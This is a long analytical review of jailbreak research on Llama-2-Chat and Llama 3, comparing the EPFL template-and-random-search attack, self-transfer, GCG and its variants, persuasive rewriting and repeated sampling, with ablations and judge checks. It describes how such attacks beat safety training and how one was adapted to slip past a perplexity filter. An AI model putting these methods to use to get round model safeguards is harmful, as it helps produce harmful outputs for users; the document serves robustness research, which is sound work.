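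The suffixes look like gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues compared them with a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code and found that, on the 7-billion-parameter model, successful suffixes relied heavily on pairs of adjacent tokens that never occur in that data. A filter that rejects such pairs stops the original attack almost completely. But random search is easy to adapt by adding a condition to step 3. Boreiko and colleagues accepted a change only if it both raised the target's probability and passed the filter, and they drew replacements from common pairs. With the filter in place, the adapted attack succeeded on 63% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter model.

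### Self-transfer

On some requests, the search fails within its 10,000 iterations. For these, the attacker can use self-transfer: first run the search on a request that is easier to jailbreak, then use the resulting suffix, instead of arbitrary tokens, to start the search on the harder request to the same model.

Self-transfer probably helps for the same reason as GCG's shared-suffix version, which also carries a suffix over from one request to the next. Much of a suffix's job is to suppress the refusal, and this differs little between requests, so a search that starts with a suffix from another request is already much closer to the point where the model complies.

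For most requests, the suffix found in advance was already nearly good enough. *JailbreakBench* reports that the attack, started from that suffix, needed an average of 25 queries per request on Llama-2-Chat 7B, out of a possible 10,000. If that average covers the successful requests, at most a tenth of them can have needed 250 queries or more, because otherwise those alone would push the average above 25.

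This matters when assessing Llama-2-Chat's safety because the difficulty of finding a good starting suffix protects the model only until someone finds one. Others can then copy the suffix and use it to attack new requests with little effort.

### What each part added on the 7-billion-parameter model

Andriushchenko and colleagues report the results for Llama-2-Chat 7B as they added each part:

| Attack | Success on 50 requests |
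|---|---|
| Template alone | 0% |
| Template and random search | 50% |
| Template, random search and self-transfer | 100% |

The paper's text gives the middle figure as 48%, a difference of one request out of 50. With self-transfer, the attack needed only one run per request to reach 100%, rather than ten.

The first row fits the earlier evidence that Llama-2-Chat almost completely resisted hand-written jailbreaks, since a template without a suffix is one. Chao and colleagues provide a rough check of this row on different requests. They deleted every word that is not in an English dictionary from the finished attack prompts, which removes most of a gibberish suffix and leaves most of the template. After this, 91% of the prompts still worked on Vicuna, but none worked on Llama-2-Chat. The template was enough to jailbreak Vicuna, while the attack on Llama-2-Chat also needed the suffix.

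The middle row is more surprising because, without self-transfer, the template and random search succeeded on only 50% of the requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B, no better than the 54% previously published for GCG on the same 50 requests. If Andriushchenko and colleagues had stopped there, readers would reasonably have taken the result as more evidence that the model is hard to break. Self-transfer added the remaining 50 points by changing the search's first guess.

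That comparison relies on GCG's October 2023 score, but later tests of GCG on other requests gave far lower scores. If those scores better reflect GCG's strength, the template and the search made a large difference on their own.

### Why the ablation can't divide the credit

An ablation measures what changes when someone adds or removes one part of a method. The table shows no gain from the template, 50 points from the search and another 50 from self-transfer, but these gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

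Suppose the log-probability that the model starts its reply to a request with "Sure" is −20.5, and that the template and the search each raise it by 10. Greedy decoding is certain to pick "Sure" once its probability exceeds one half, which is a log-probability of about −0.7. Either the template or the search alone raises the log-probability only to −10.5, or about 1 in 36,000, and the model refuses. Together they raise it to −0.5, and the attack succeeds. If they are added one at a time, the second appears to be responsible for the entire success, although both contributed equally.

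To see how much this matters for the real attack, let a be the success rate of random search without the template, and b the rate of random search with self-transfer but without the template. Andriushchenko and colleagues report neither. Self-transfer makes sense only once there is a search, so there are three possible orders. Taking the success rate of the bare request as zero, the percentage points credited to each part are:

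| Order of adding parts | Template | Search | Self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, search, self-transfer | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Search, template, self-transfer | 50 − a | a | 50 |
| Search, self-transfer, template | 100 − b | a | b − a |

One way to divide the credit fairly among the three parts is to average the rows, following the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The template then gets (150 − a − b)/3 points, the search (50 + 2a)/3 and self-transfer (100 + b − a)/3. If adding a part never lowers the success rate, a lies between 0 and 50, and b between a and 100. The template's share could therefore be anything from 0 to 50 points, even though the first row of the published table shows zero. The search gets between 17 and 50 points, and self-transfer between 33 and 67, which makes self-transfer the only part certain to get at least a third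 of the credit.

Sitawarin and colleagues offer some evidence about a. In February 2024 they tested a random search without a template on Llama-2-Chat 7B, using Meta's system prompt and 50 AdvBench requests. Two people read the replies and counted only those that would clearly help someone do harm. The attack succeeded on 26% of the requests within 25,000 queries. If a were 26, the template's share would be between 8 and 33 points.

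That figure is a poor substitute for the missing test, though. Sitawarin and colleagues designed their search for commercial interfaces that reveal only the five most likely tokens, so it often needed several queries to score one candidate. It also targeted a full opening sentence, whereas the EPFL attack needs only one token. When they removed these restrictions and ran a gradient-free search for 1,000 steps of 512 candidates, the model produced the exact target sentence on 78% of requests. That version used a target better suited to Llama-2-Chat's reply format and 512,000 evaluations per request, 51 times as many as one run of the EPFL search.

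So a gradient-free search can break most requests to this model without any template, given enough computation. The template may mainly have reduced the computation the search needed, rather than made the attack possible. Nobody has published the direct test, which would run the EPFL search without the template and keep the budget, target and judge the same.

The gap for b is harder to fill because the borrowed suffix was optimized with the template in place. A proper test would have to find a new starting suffix without the template and then transfer it.

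For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, there is no result for the search without self-transfer, so the published 100% doesn't show which parts of the attack those models required. The shares from the smallest model may not apply to them. In the re-run by Boreiko and colleagues, the template and search succeeded on 96% of requests for the 13-billion-parameter model and 82% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the attack may have needed less help on the larger model.

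### Whether a larger budget explains the result

A search that runs for longer will usually find more. If the EPFL attack had simply used more computation than GCG, its success would show that earlier researchers stopped too soon, and the details of the method would matter less. The most each attack can use on one request is:

| Attack | Model evaluations | Approximate tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
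| GCG, default settings | 256,000 | 17 million |
| Random search, one run | 10,000 | 8 million |
| Random search, ten runs | 100,000 | 80 million |

A full run of random search uses about a twenty-sixth as many model evaluations as GCG, and even ten runs use less than half as many. Its advantage is smaller in tokens, shown in the last column, because its template is long. Based on averages reported by Chao and colleagues, a query is about 800 tokens long in the EPFL attack and about 66 in GCG. The token figures for random search are estimates, calculated by multiplying that query length by the number of evaluations. One run still uses fewer tokens than GCG, but ten runs would use nearly five times as many.

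Even so, the budget explanation doesn't hold, because the attack reached a 100% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model with a single run per request. Boreiko and colleagues also measured computation in arithmetic operations, which accounts for prompt length. Of the five attacks they compared, the template with random search had the highest success rate and used the least computation.

These counts leave out some work done in advance. The starting suffix came from earlier searches, and Chao and colleagues say that their average of 25 queries excludes the work of finding it and designing the template. Including the suffix search would make little difference. Even if it had taken ten full runs, or 100,000 evaluations, that would add 2,000 evaluations per request when spread over 50 requests. Designing the template took a person's time, and no paper reports how much. A fair summary is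 that the EPFL researchers used less computation than GCG's users but more human effort.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-Chat 7B for 1,000 steps, twice the usual number. Its attack success rate reached 50% at around step 400 and 56% by step 500, but the remaining 500 steps, another 256,000 evaluations, brought no improvement. Researchers who checked the 56% result by doubling GCG's budget would have wrongly concluded that it was a real limit.

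### Checking the judge

All the 100% figures use GPT-4 as the judge of the replies. To see how much this mattered, Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the attack with four judges. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate ranged from 88% to 100%. Even by the strictest judge's count, the attack succeeded on 44 of the 50 requests, well above GCG's 54% on this set, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting GPT-4.

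Results for a second template depended much more on the judge. Its success rate was 76% according to GPT-4 but 16% according to the rule-based judge, which looks for refusal phrases. On 50 requests, that is 38 successes against 8, so at least 30 of the replies that GPT-4 counted as harmful contained a phrase on the refusal list. The rule-based judge usually makes the opposite mistake. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels, the rule-based judge counted 64% of the replies that people considered harmless as successful jailbreaks, and missed only 9% of the harmful ones.

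Perhaps the second template drew out answers that include a warning or an apology along with the harmful content, which a phrase list would wrongly count as refusals. Or GPT-4 may have counted too many replies as jailbreaks. Someone would have to read the replies to find out. The two numbers do show that the choice of template matters, and that the judges' agreement on the main attack can't be assumed for other prompts.

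Fifty successes out of fifty also don't rule out occasional failures on other requests. If the 50 were a random sample from a larger collection, the true success rate could be as low as about 94%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the PAIR researchers chose them by hand, so they were not a random sample.

### The same test for both attacks

The best-controlled comparison between this attack and GCG comes from *JailbreakBench*, which tested both on the same 100 requests, with Meta's system prompt, greedy decoding and replies of up to 150 tokens. Chao and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, a later Meta model, as the judge and did not let attackers use it while developing their prompts. The EPFL attack scored 90% and GCG scored 3%, while PAIR and the most popular hand-written template both scored 0%.

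The requests came from different places, and the gap appears in every group:

| Source of requests | Number | Template, search and self-transfer | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 18 | 100% | 6% |
| HarmBench and a related competition | 27 | 93% | 4% |
| New for JailbreakBench | 55 | 85% | 2% |

The EPFL attack did best on requests from AdvBench, which its designers had worked with, and somewhat worse on new ones. They may have fitted the attack to a certain kind of request, though Chao and colleagues suspect that the groups of requests differ mainly in their mix of topics. Either way, the drop is small compared with the gap between this attack and GCG, and an 85% success rate on requests written for a different benchmark is hard to reconcile with the model being robust.

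The judge, Llama-3-70B, is also unlikely to explain the gap. Measured against human labels, it wrongly counted about 12% of harmless replies as successes, too few to make a weak attack score 90%. Boreiko and colleagues checked the same judge against their own labels and found that it missed 42% of real successes. If it had missed the same share of GCG's successes, GCG's true success rate would have been about 5%.

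GCG's 3% is so far below its score of 54% on the AdvBench subset that a skeptical reader might suspect a bad run. Here the re-run by Boreiko and colleagues is useful. None of the EPFL researchers were among its authors, although they discussed with them how to adapt the attack to the filter. It covered 300 HarmBench requests, all except the copyright ones, with Llama 2's system prompt on every model and HarmBench's classifier as the judge:

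| Model | Template and random search | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 96% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 9% |

GCG's scores on Llama-2-Chat are in line with HarmBench's own, so this looks like a fair version of GCG. The EPFL attack did not reach 100%, and it failed on nearly one in five requests to the 7-billion-parameter model. It led GCG by 46 points on that model, about half its lead in *JailbreakBench*, and by 68 points on the 13-billion-parameter model. The size of the lead depends a great deal on the test, but the EPFL attack was ahead in both.

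### Llama-3-8B and the order of the models

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, within weeks of the EPFL paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues added the 8-billion-parameter version to their tests, and the template with random search reached a 100% success rate on the 50 requests without self-transfer. The same combination had reached only 50% on Llama-2-Chat 7B. Self-transfer therefore addressed a difficulty with Llama-2-Chat that did not arise with Llama 3.

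By this measure, the newer model was easier to break than the older one. Boreiko and colleagues found the same order in their larger test, which surprised them because they expected Meta to have put more effort into the safety training of its later models. Of the six Llama models they tested, Llama-2-Chat 7B was the most resistant to the template and random search. This gives some support to its reputation for being harder to break than comparable models, although it withstood the attack on only 18% of requests.

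GCG ranks the two models in the opposite order. Its success rate was 36% on Llama-2-Chat 7B and 9% on Llama-3-8B, so a developer who had only GCG's results would conclude that Meta had made its models about four times as hard to attack. With the other attack, the share of requests on which it failed fell from 18% to 5%. Boreiko and colleagues suggest a possible reason. The suffixes that worked on Llama 3.1, a slightly later version, used token pairs that were more common than those in the suffixes that worked on Llama-2-Chat, which may mean that Meta had trained its newer models against gibberish. Such training would make GCG less effective but leave a template written in ordinary English largely unaffected.

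## Experiments that changed one part of gradient-guided search

The EPFL attack differed from GCG in its template, target, search method and starting suffix, so its success doesn't show which of these differences explain GCG's failures. Later researchers kept GCG's gradient-guided search and changed parts of it. They often tested on Llama-2-Chat 7B, where plain GCG succeeded on only about half of their requests, which left plenty of room for improvement. They wanted better attacks, but their results also help explain why GCG failed. If a small change makes the attack succeed on many more requests, the earlier failures came partly from whatever it replaced.

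### The I-GCG ablation

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, built an attack called I-GCG from three changes:

- They lengthened the target with a phrase in which the model describes its own output as harmful, because some replies had begun with GCG's usual target and then refused.
- They let each step replace several tokens instead of one.
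- They started each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, much like self-transfer, which the EPFL researchers proposed at about the same time.

The experiments tested each change alone on Llama-2-Chat 7B with 50 AdvBench requests. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained no refusal phrase, ChatGPT-3.5 judged it harmful, and a person agreed.

| Version | Success | Average steps |
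|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 54% | 510 |
| New target only | 82% | 955 |
| Several tokens per step only | 72% | 418 |
| Borrowed start only | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

On its own, the new target raised plain GCG's attack success rate by 28 percentage points, replacing several tokens raised it by 18, and the borrowed start raised it by 14. These gains sum to 60 points, but plain GCG had failed on only 46% of requests, so more than one of the changes must have worked on some of the same requests.

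The table has no row for the full attack with one change removed, so it doesn't show whether the attack needs all three. Averaging each change's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, as for the EPFL attack, attributes 13 to 29 of the 46 points to the new target, 7 to 20 to the multi-token steps, and 5 to 18 to the borrowed start. The new target probably contributed the most, but the ranges overlap.

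Luck could also account for some of these gains. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran plain GCG on the same model with five random seeds and got success rates of 44%, 46%, 52%, 62% and 68%. One unmodified run did as well as the borrowed start in Jia and colleagues' table. The two papers' set-ups differed, but a gain of 14 points on 50 requests is clearly within the range that chance can produce. The 72% for multi-token steps is only just outside that range, while the 82% and the 100% are hard to explain by luck.

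Searches with the new target averaged 955 steps, so many ran far beyond GCG's usual 500. The extra steps probably don't explain the new target's gain, though, because doubling GCG's steps brought no improvement in a test by Sitawarin and colleagues.

### Changing what the search tries to achieve

The exact wording of I-GCG's target seems to matter little. Jia and colleagues tried five other phrases with a similar meaning, and the attack had a 100% success rate with each.

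In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined GCG's loss function. In a pilot experiment, they ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured on how many requests each suffix succeeded. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either in the final batch or over the whole run. GCG always moves to the candidate with the lowest loss, so it can pass over a more successful suffix it has already found.

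They attribute this to GCG's loss, which weights every token of the target equally, although the first few largely determine whether the model complies. Suppose the target has 20 tokens. With one suffix, the first token has a probability of 1% and each later token 99%, given the ones before it, for a loss of about 4.8. With another suffix, the first token has a probability of 90% and each later token 70%, for a loss of about 6.9. GCG would select the first suffix because its loss is lower, even though the model's reply will almost certainly not start with the target's first token. With the second suffix, greedy decoding produces the whole target.

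Zhou and colleagues made two changes. They gave early tokens more weight, and they added a penalty for refusal phrases such as apologies. In simplified form, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} w_i \log p(t_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{r} \log\big(1 - p(r)\big), \qquad w_i = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi i}{2H}\right)$$

where p(t_i) is the probability of the i-th target token given everything before it, r runs over the refusal phrases and the places where they could occur, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weights fall from about 1 at the start of the target to 0.5 at the end. The penalty is close to zero once a refusal is unlikely. Simply adding log p(r) to the loss would have let the search lower it without limit by making refusals ever rarer, at the expense of the target.

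The paper's formula multiplies each probability by its weight before taking the logarithm. If the program did this, the weights would only add a constant to the loss and wouldn't change the search, so it presumably multiplies the logarithms by the weights, as described above.

For the main tests, Zhou and colleagues optimized one shared suffix on 25 requests, with 500 steps, 512 candidates per step and Meta's default system prompt. On Llama-2-Chat 13B, the new loss raised success on AdvBench from 53% to 64% when measured with HarmBench's classifier, and from 24% to 38% when measured with a list of refusal phrases. In their plots for the 7B model, the new loss beats GCG on average and in the best run. It also beat GCG on JailbreakBench's requests with the refusal penalty switched off, so the weighting must account for part of the gain. The new loss increased running time by less than 1%.

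*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) added a different term to the search objective, which rewarded suffixes that received more attention. A language model's attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes when it produces the next one. Wang and colleagues added the term because, as GCG ran on Llama-2-Chat 7B, the average weight on the suffix rose along with the success rate, while the weight on the request and the system prompt tended to fall. With 100 AdvBench requests, 500 steps and GPT-4 as the judge, success rose from 48% to 58% on the 7B model and from 47% to 51% on the 13B model. For a single suffix shared across requests, success on 100 held-out requests rose from 87% to 100% on the 7B model.

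The single-request gains are small enough that any one of them could be luck, but the rate rose on all seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, which is harder to attribute to luck. Jeong and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran the same attack on Llama-2-Chat. It scored 42% against plain GCG's 52% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 20% against 58% on the 13-billion-parameter one. The attention term may help only with careful settings.

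### Changing where the search starts

I-GCG starts its searches from a borrowed suffix. Jia and colleagues noticed that requests on some topics, such as fraud, were quicker to jailbreak than others. They picked a fraud request at random, ran the full I-GCG attack on it and used the resulting suffix to start the other searches. The "borrowed start only" row is therefore not a pure test of initialization, because the other two changes had helped to find the suffix. Its average of 64 steps also excludes the steps in that first search.

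Wang and colleagues offer a useful comparison, because they varied the start and the objective on the same requests with the same judge. One of their starting points came from AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly mutates and recombines hand-written jailbreaks. These are GPT-4's scores for Llama-2-Chat 7B:

| Starting text | No further search | GCG | GCG with the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard suffix | 0% | 48% | 58% |
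| An example of a harmful question and its answer | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| AutoDAN's prompt | 35% | 86% | 91% |

Starting from AutoDAN's prompts raised GCG's success rate by 38 points, from 48% to 86%, while the attention term added 5 or 10 points. Running the two attacks separately could not have done as well. AutoDAN alone succeeded on 35% of the requests, so the two attacks together would have reached at most 83%, even if they had succeeded on entirely different requests.

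AutoDAN's prompts give GCG more than a good starting point for its search. They are long and mostly readable, so they may work like the EPFL template, and AutoDAN had already run for 100 iterations on each request before GCG began. Starting from the example conversation was much less effective, and its gain of 8 points could be chance.

A good starting suffix may matter most when computation is limited. *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Yan, 2024) describes an attack from a contest run by AI Singapore, which allowed 100 steps with 32 candidates each, or about 3,200 model evaluations instead of GCG's usual 256,000. The attack, which also used a template, succeeded on 66% of the contest's requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B, and on 91% when it started with suffixes from an earlier round.

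A suffix found for one request can work on most others unchanged. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, which Huang, Shah and colleagues published in 2025 under a slightly different title, describes 50 suffixes that GCG found on Llama-2, each optimized on a single harmful request. The best suffix worked on 92% of all the requests. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that some suffixes directly suppress the model's refusals, rather than only forcing it to produce one particular target.

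The 92% figure is for the best of 50 suffixes, so a typical suffix is presumably much less general. But an attacker can generate 50 suffixes and keep the best. Zou and colleagues' shared suffix had already suggested that GCG's individual searches miss many working suffixes. That suffix needed 25 training requests, while the 92% suffix needed only one.

### Changing how and where the tokens change

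I-GCG can change several tokens in one update, whereas GCG keeps only the best single-token change. I-GCG takes the seven candidates with the lowest losses and merges them one at a time, so the first merged suffix contains the best change, the second contains the best two, and so on up to seven. If two changes affect the same position, the later one replaces the earlier. I-GCG then computes the loss for each merged suffix and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

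This adds only a few evaluations to each step, and it can't do worse than GCG on that step because the best single change is among the options. It can also change several tokens at once when the combination lowers the loss further. On one randomly chosen request to Llama-2-Chat 7B, Jia and colleagues found that the loss leveled off after about 400 steps instead of 2,000.

In their ablation, this rule raised success from 54% to 72%. Jeong and colleagues tested a variant that also merges up to seven changes and got 62%, compared with 52% for plain GCG. This gain was also small enough to be chance. Jia and colleagues tested two other changes to the search that barely helped. One gives GCG momentum by carrying over gradient information from earlier steps, and the other screens candidates with a smaller model. Both reached 56%, one request more than plain GCG.

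SlotGCG changes the position of the adversarial tokens, which GCG puts in a suffix at the end of the request. In a pilot test on Llama-2-Chat 7B, Jeong and colleagues took 50 requests, inserted five tokens at each possible position in turn, and ran 100 steps of GCG. The position with the lowest final loss varied from request to request and was never the end. If all positions were equally good, the end should have had the lowest loss for a few of the 50 requests, even with a dozen or more possible positions.

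Testing every position this way is too slow for a practical attack, so SlotGCG uses attention to choose positions. Positions tended to reach a lower loss if the tokens inserted there drew more attention from the tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. SlotGCG inserts a probe token at every position, runs the model once to measure this attention, and divides 20 adversarial tokens among the positions, giving more to those that scored higher. This takes about 0.2 seconds, and GCG then optimizes the tokens as usual.

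On Llama-2-Chat 7B, this change raised success from 52% to 80% and cut the mean number of steps to a success from 138 to 40.5. The tests used 50 AdvBench requests and no system prompt. Each search stopped when GPT-4 judged a reply harmful or after 500 steps, and a person then checked the result.

SlotGCG's gain is less likely to be due to chance than most of the others. Over five seeds, SlotGCG averaged 81%, compared with 54% for plain GCG, and its worst run (70%) beat GCG's best (68%). It helped much less on models that were already easier to attack, adding 6 points on Vicuna and nothing on Mistral.

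Early stopping makes both attacks look weaker than they are. In the main run of plain GCG, GPT-4 counted 66% of the attacks as successes, but people confirmed only 52%. When GPT-4 mistook a useless reply for a success, the search stopped without using its remaining steps.

### Many short searches instead of one long one

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, suspected that GCG narrows to one line of search too early. Their attack, BOSS, runs ten separate searches of 30 steps, picks four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for another 50 steps, for the same total of 500.

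The BOSS experiments optimized a shared suffix on 20 HarmBench requests, with 128 candidates per step, and tested it on 200. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. On Llama-2-Chat 7B, BOSS raised GCG's average success rate over three seeds from 43.7% to 78.7% and I-GCG's from 29.8% to 66.8%. It also raised the rate for GJO, a variant that loosens GCG's target, from 64.3% to 82.7%.

BOSS also changes how the attack chooses among suffixes, so these gains don't come from breadth alone, despite the paper's title. GCG ranks suffixes by their average loss over the training requests, so very low losses on a few easy requests can make a poor suffix look good. BOSS first favors suffixes that bring many requests below a loss threshold. It then ranks them using both the average loss over all requests and the average over the harder half.

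Xiao and colleagues also tested a version that used these rules to choose the four suffixes to continue, but chose the final suffix by average loss. With GCG as the underlying search, this version scored 55.0%. Using the rules for the final choice as well raised the score to 78.7%, so about 24 of the 35 points gained came from picking a different suffix from the same search. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the lowest loss is a poor guide to the best suffix. The final choice mattered less for the other two attacks, adding 15 of I-GCG's 37 points and 6 of GJO's 18.

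A cleaner test of breadth varied only the number of initial searches and kept the total at 500 steps. Several searches generally did better than one, and the best results often came from around ten. However, these scores are for suffixes transferred to seven other models, so they don't show how much breadth alone helps against Llama-2-Chat.

BOSS also cut GCG's running time from 471 minutes to 195. Both versions make 500 updates, so BOSS didn't save time by making fewer. Perhaps it ran its short searches in parallel. The paper also seems rushed, since the standard deviations in an appendix table for another source model are labeled as placeholders.

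### Whether faster searches break more requests

Many of these papers report both fewer steps and higher success, but a faster search does not always raise the success rate at a fixed step limit. Let F(B) be the share of requests that an attack breaks within B steps. If a change only makes every search c times faster, the success rate at that limit goes from F(B) to F(cB), which is an improvement only if F is still rising between B and cB. In Sitawarin and colleagues' test of plain GCG, the curve was flat from 500 to 1,000 steps, so doubling the speed alone would not have raised its success rate at 500 steps.

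Liu and colleagues' selection rule let GCG succeed in far fewer steps but barely raised its success rate. At each step, the rule has the model reply to the five candidates with the lowest losses, checks the replies for harmful content, and prefers a candidate whose reply contained some. They tested it as the only change to GCG on 50 requests from the contest, with up to 1,000 steps. The average number of steps fell from 540 to 160, while the success rate rose from 46% to 48%, a difference of one request.

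I-GCG's borrowed start also improved speed much more than success. The search failed on 16 of the 50 requests, and the average of 64 steps must exclude them, because counting each failure as even 500 steps would have raised the average to at least 160. If the limit was the same as for the new target, the failed searches had hundreds more steps available than the average successful one needed. The new target, by contrast, produced more successes but longer searches.

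SlotGCG was 3.4 times as fast on the requests it broke, and its success rate was 28 percentage points higher. That is a larger gain in success than GCG's flat curve would suggest from speed alone. Still, some requests fail only because the attack runs out of steps. The request that took plain GCG about 2,000 steps would have counted as a failure under a 500-step limit, and I-GCG's update rule brought it within that limit.

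### Comparing the changes

These are the main results on Llama-2-Chat 7B from tests that added one change to plain GCG, or something close to one:

| Change | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target text | Jia and colleagues | 54% | 82% |
| Attention term | Wang and colleagues | 48% | 58% |
| Attention term | Jeong and colleagues | 52% | 42% |
| Template with a matching target | Liu and colleagues | 46% | 80% |
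| Start from another request's suffix | Jia and colleagues | 54% | 68% |
| Start from AutoDAN's prompt | Wang and colleagues | 48% | 86% |
| Several tokens per step | Jia and colleagues | 54% | 72% |
| Several tokens per step | Jeong and colleagues | 52% | 62% |
| Token positions | Jeong and colleagues | 52% | 80% |
| Short searches and new selection rules | Xiao and colleagues | 44% | 79% |

Comparisons between rows are rough because the studies used different requests, judges and limits. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than competing ones. Jia and colleagues tried merging different numbers of candidates on this model before choosing seven, and Jeong and colleagues compared six settings for spreading tokens over positions, while plain GCG kept its standard settings. I-GCG scored 100% in its inventors' tests but 54% when Liu and colleagues ran it, and it did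 worse than plain GCG in Xiao and colleagues' shared-suffix test. Either its advantage depends on details that other groups didn't reproduce, or it doesn't extend to other set-ups.

Initialization has the best support. It helped in tests by three separate groups working with GCG, and self-transfer added 50 points to the EPFL attack, which uses no gradients. A plausible reason is that one suffix can work on most requests. However, the gain in I-GCG's ablation could be luck, and the AutoDAN start also acts as a template. Part of the benefit of a borrowed start also comes from earlier search steps that the step count leaves out.

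The evidence for changing the objective is nearly as strong, but it depends more on which change is made. I-GCG's new target produced the largest gain in its ablation, and weighting the early tokens also helped, but the attention term failed when another group tested it. Zhou and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues also found, using different methods, that selecting suffixes by GCG's loss often gives the wrong one.

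The evidence is weakest for simply running GCG for longer. Changing several tokens at once, or placing them elsewhere in the prompt, helped more with the same number of steps. Restarting a stuck search with a new seed may also be a better use of computation than extending it. The success rates of Jeong and colleagues' worst and best runs of plain GCG differed by 24 points, so the best run broke at least 12 requests that the worst one did not.

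## Repeated attempts: restarts, sampling and rewritten requests

Running plain GCG with five random seeds on each request and keeping any suffix that works would produce a higher attack success rate than running it once, even though the model and the attack are the same.

Two of the highest scores on Llama-2-Chat before April 2024 came from making many more attempts per request. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sampled 392 replies to each request and reached 89% on the 13-billion-parameter model. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sent the 7-billion-parameter model up to 400 rewritten versions of each request and reached 92%.

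An attacker can restart a search, sample another reply to the same prompt, or rewrite the request. Repetition helps only if something changes between attempts, so resending the same prompt is useless under greedy decoding. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

### How the score rises with more attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

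$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Requests differ in difficulty, so let p_i be the chance for request i. The expected success rate over n requests is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)^k$$

These three imaginary sets of requests all have a 10% success rate with one attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 10% | 65% | 100% |
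| 20% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the score rises fastest with more attempts when all requests are equally hard. If some requests are harder than others, early attempts succeed on the easy ones, and later attempts go mostly to requests on which the attack rarely or never works.

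Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in attacks on several leading models with 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests fell much more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of success per attempt. Llama-3-8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average.

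Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, their model gives

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k \approx C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. To halve the share of unbroken requests, an attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if α is 1 and nearly six times as many if α is 0.4. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the score at 1,000 attempts with an average error of about 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law of this kind, so extrapolating much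 further is risky.

### Persuasive rewriting on Llama-2-Chat 7B

For their attack, persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic and endorsement by an authority, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any of them. PAP tries the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4 gives the target model's reply the highest harmfulness score. If all 40 fail, it repeats them, for up to ten passes.

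On the 50-request subset of AdvBench, Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 68% within three passes and 92% within ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the figure for one pass as 46%. The table compares these results with two calculations that start from the 46%:

| Passes | Reported | Same chance for every request | Chances spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 68% | 84% | 72% |
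| 10 | 92% | 99.8% | 89% |

If the attack had an independent 46% chance of succeeding on each request in each pass, it would still fail on about one request in 500 after ten passes. In the experiment, it failed on four out of 50.

The last column uses the Beta model with α set to 1 and β to 1.17, which spreads the requests' chances almost evenly between 0 and 1. The share of unbroken requests after k passes is then 1.17/(1.17 + k). This comes within about two requests of each reported result, so a wide range of difficulty is enough to produce the slow rise, even if there are no requests that rewriting could never break. Three data points can't establish the exact shape, though, and the passes may not have been independent. Zeng and colleagues mention using greedy decoding to limit random variation, so the later passes may have repeated much of what the earlier ones tried.

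The 46% already reflects multiple attempts, because a single pass can include 40 different prompts. If each prompt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, about 46% of passes would succeed. The 92% comes from up to 400 prompts per request.

This helps explain HarmBench's 2.7% for its simplified version of PAP. HarmBench averages over prompts, so that figure is close to a success rate per prompt, and it is higher than 1.5%. The two studies also differed in their requests, judges and rewriting models, but most of the gap between 2.7% and 92% could come from how they count successes.

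### Changing how the model picks its words

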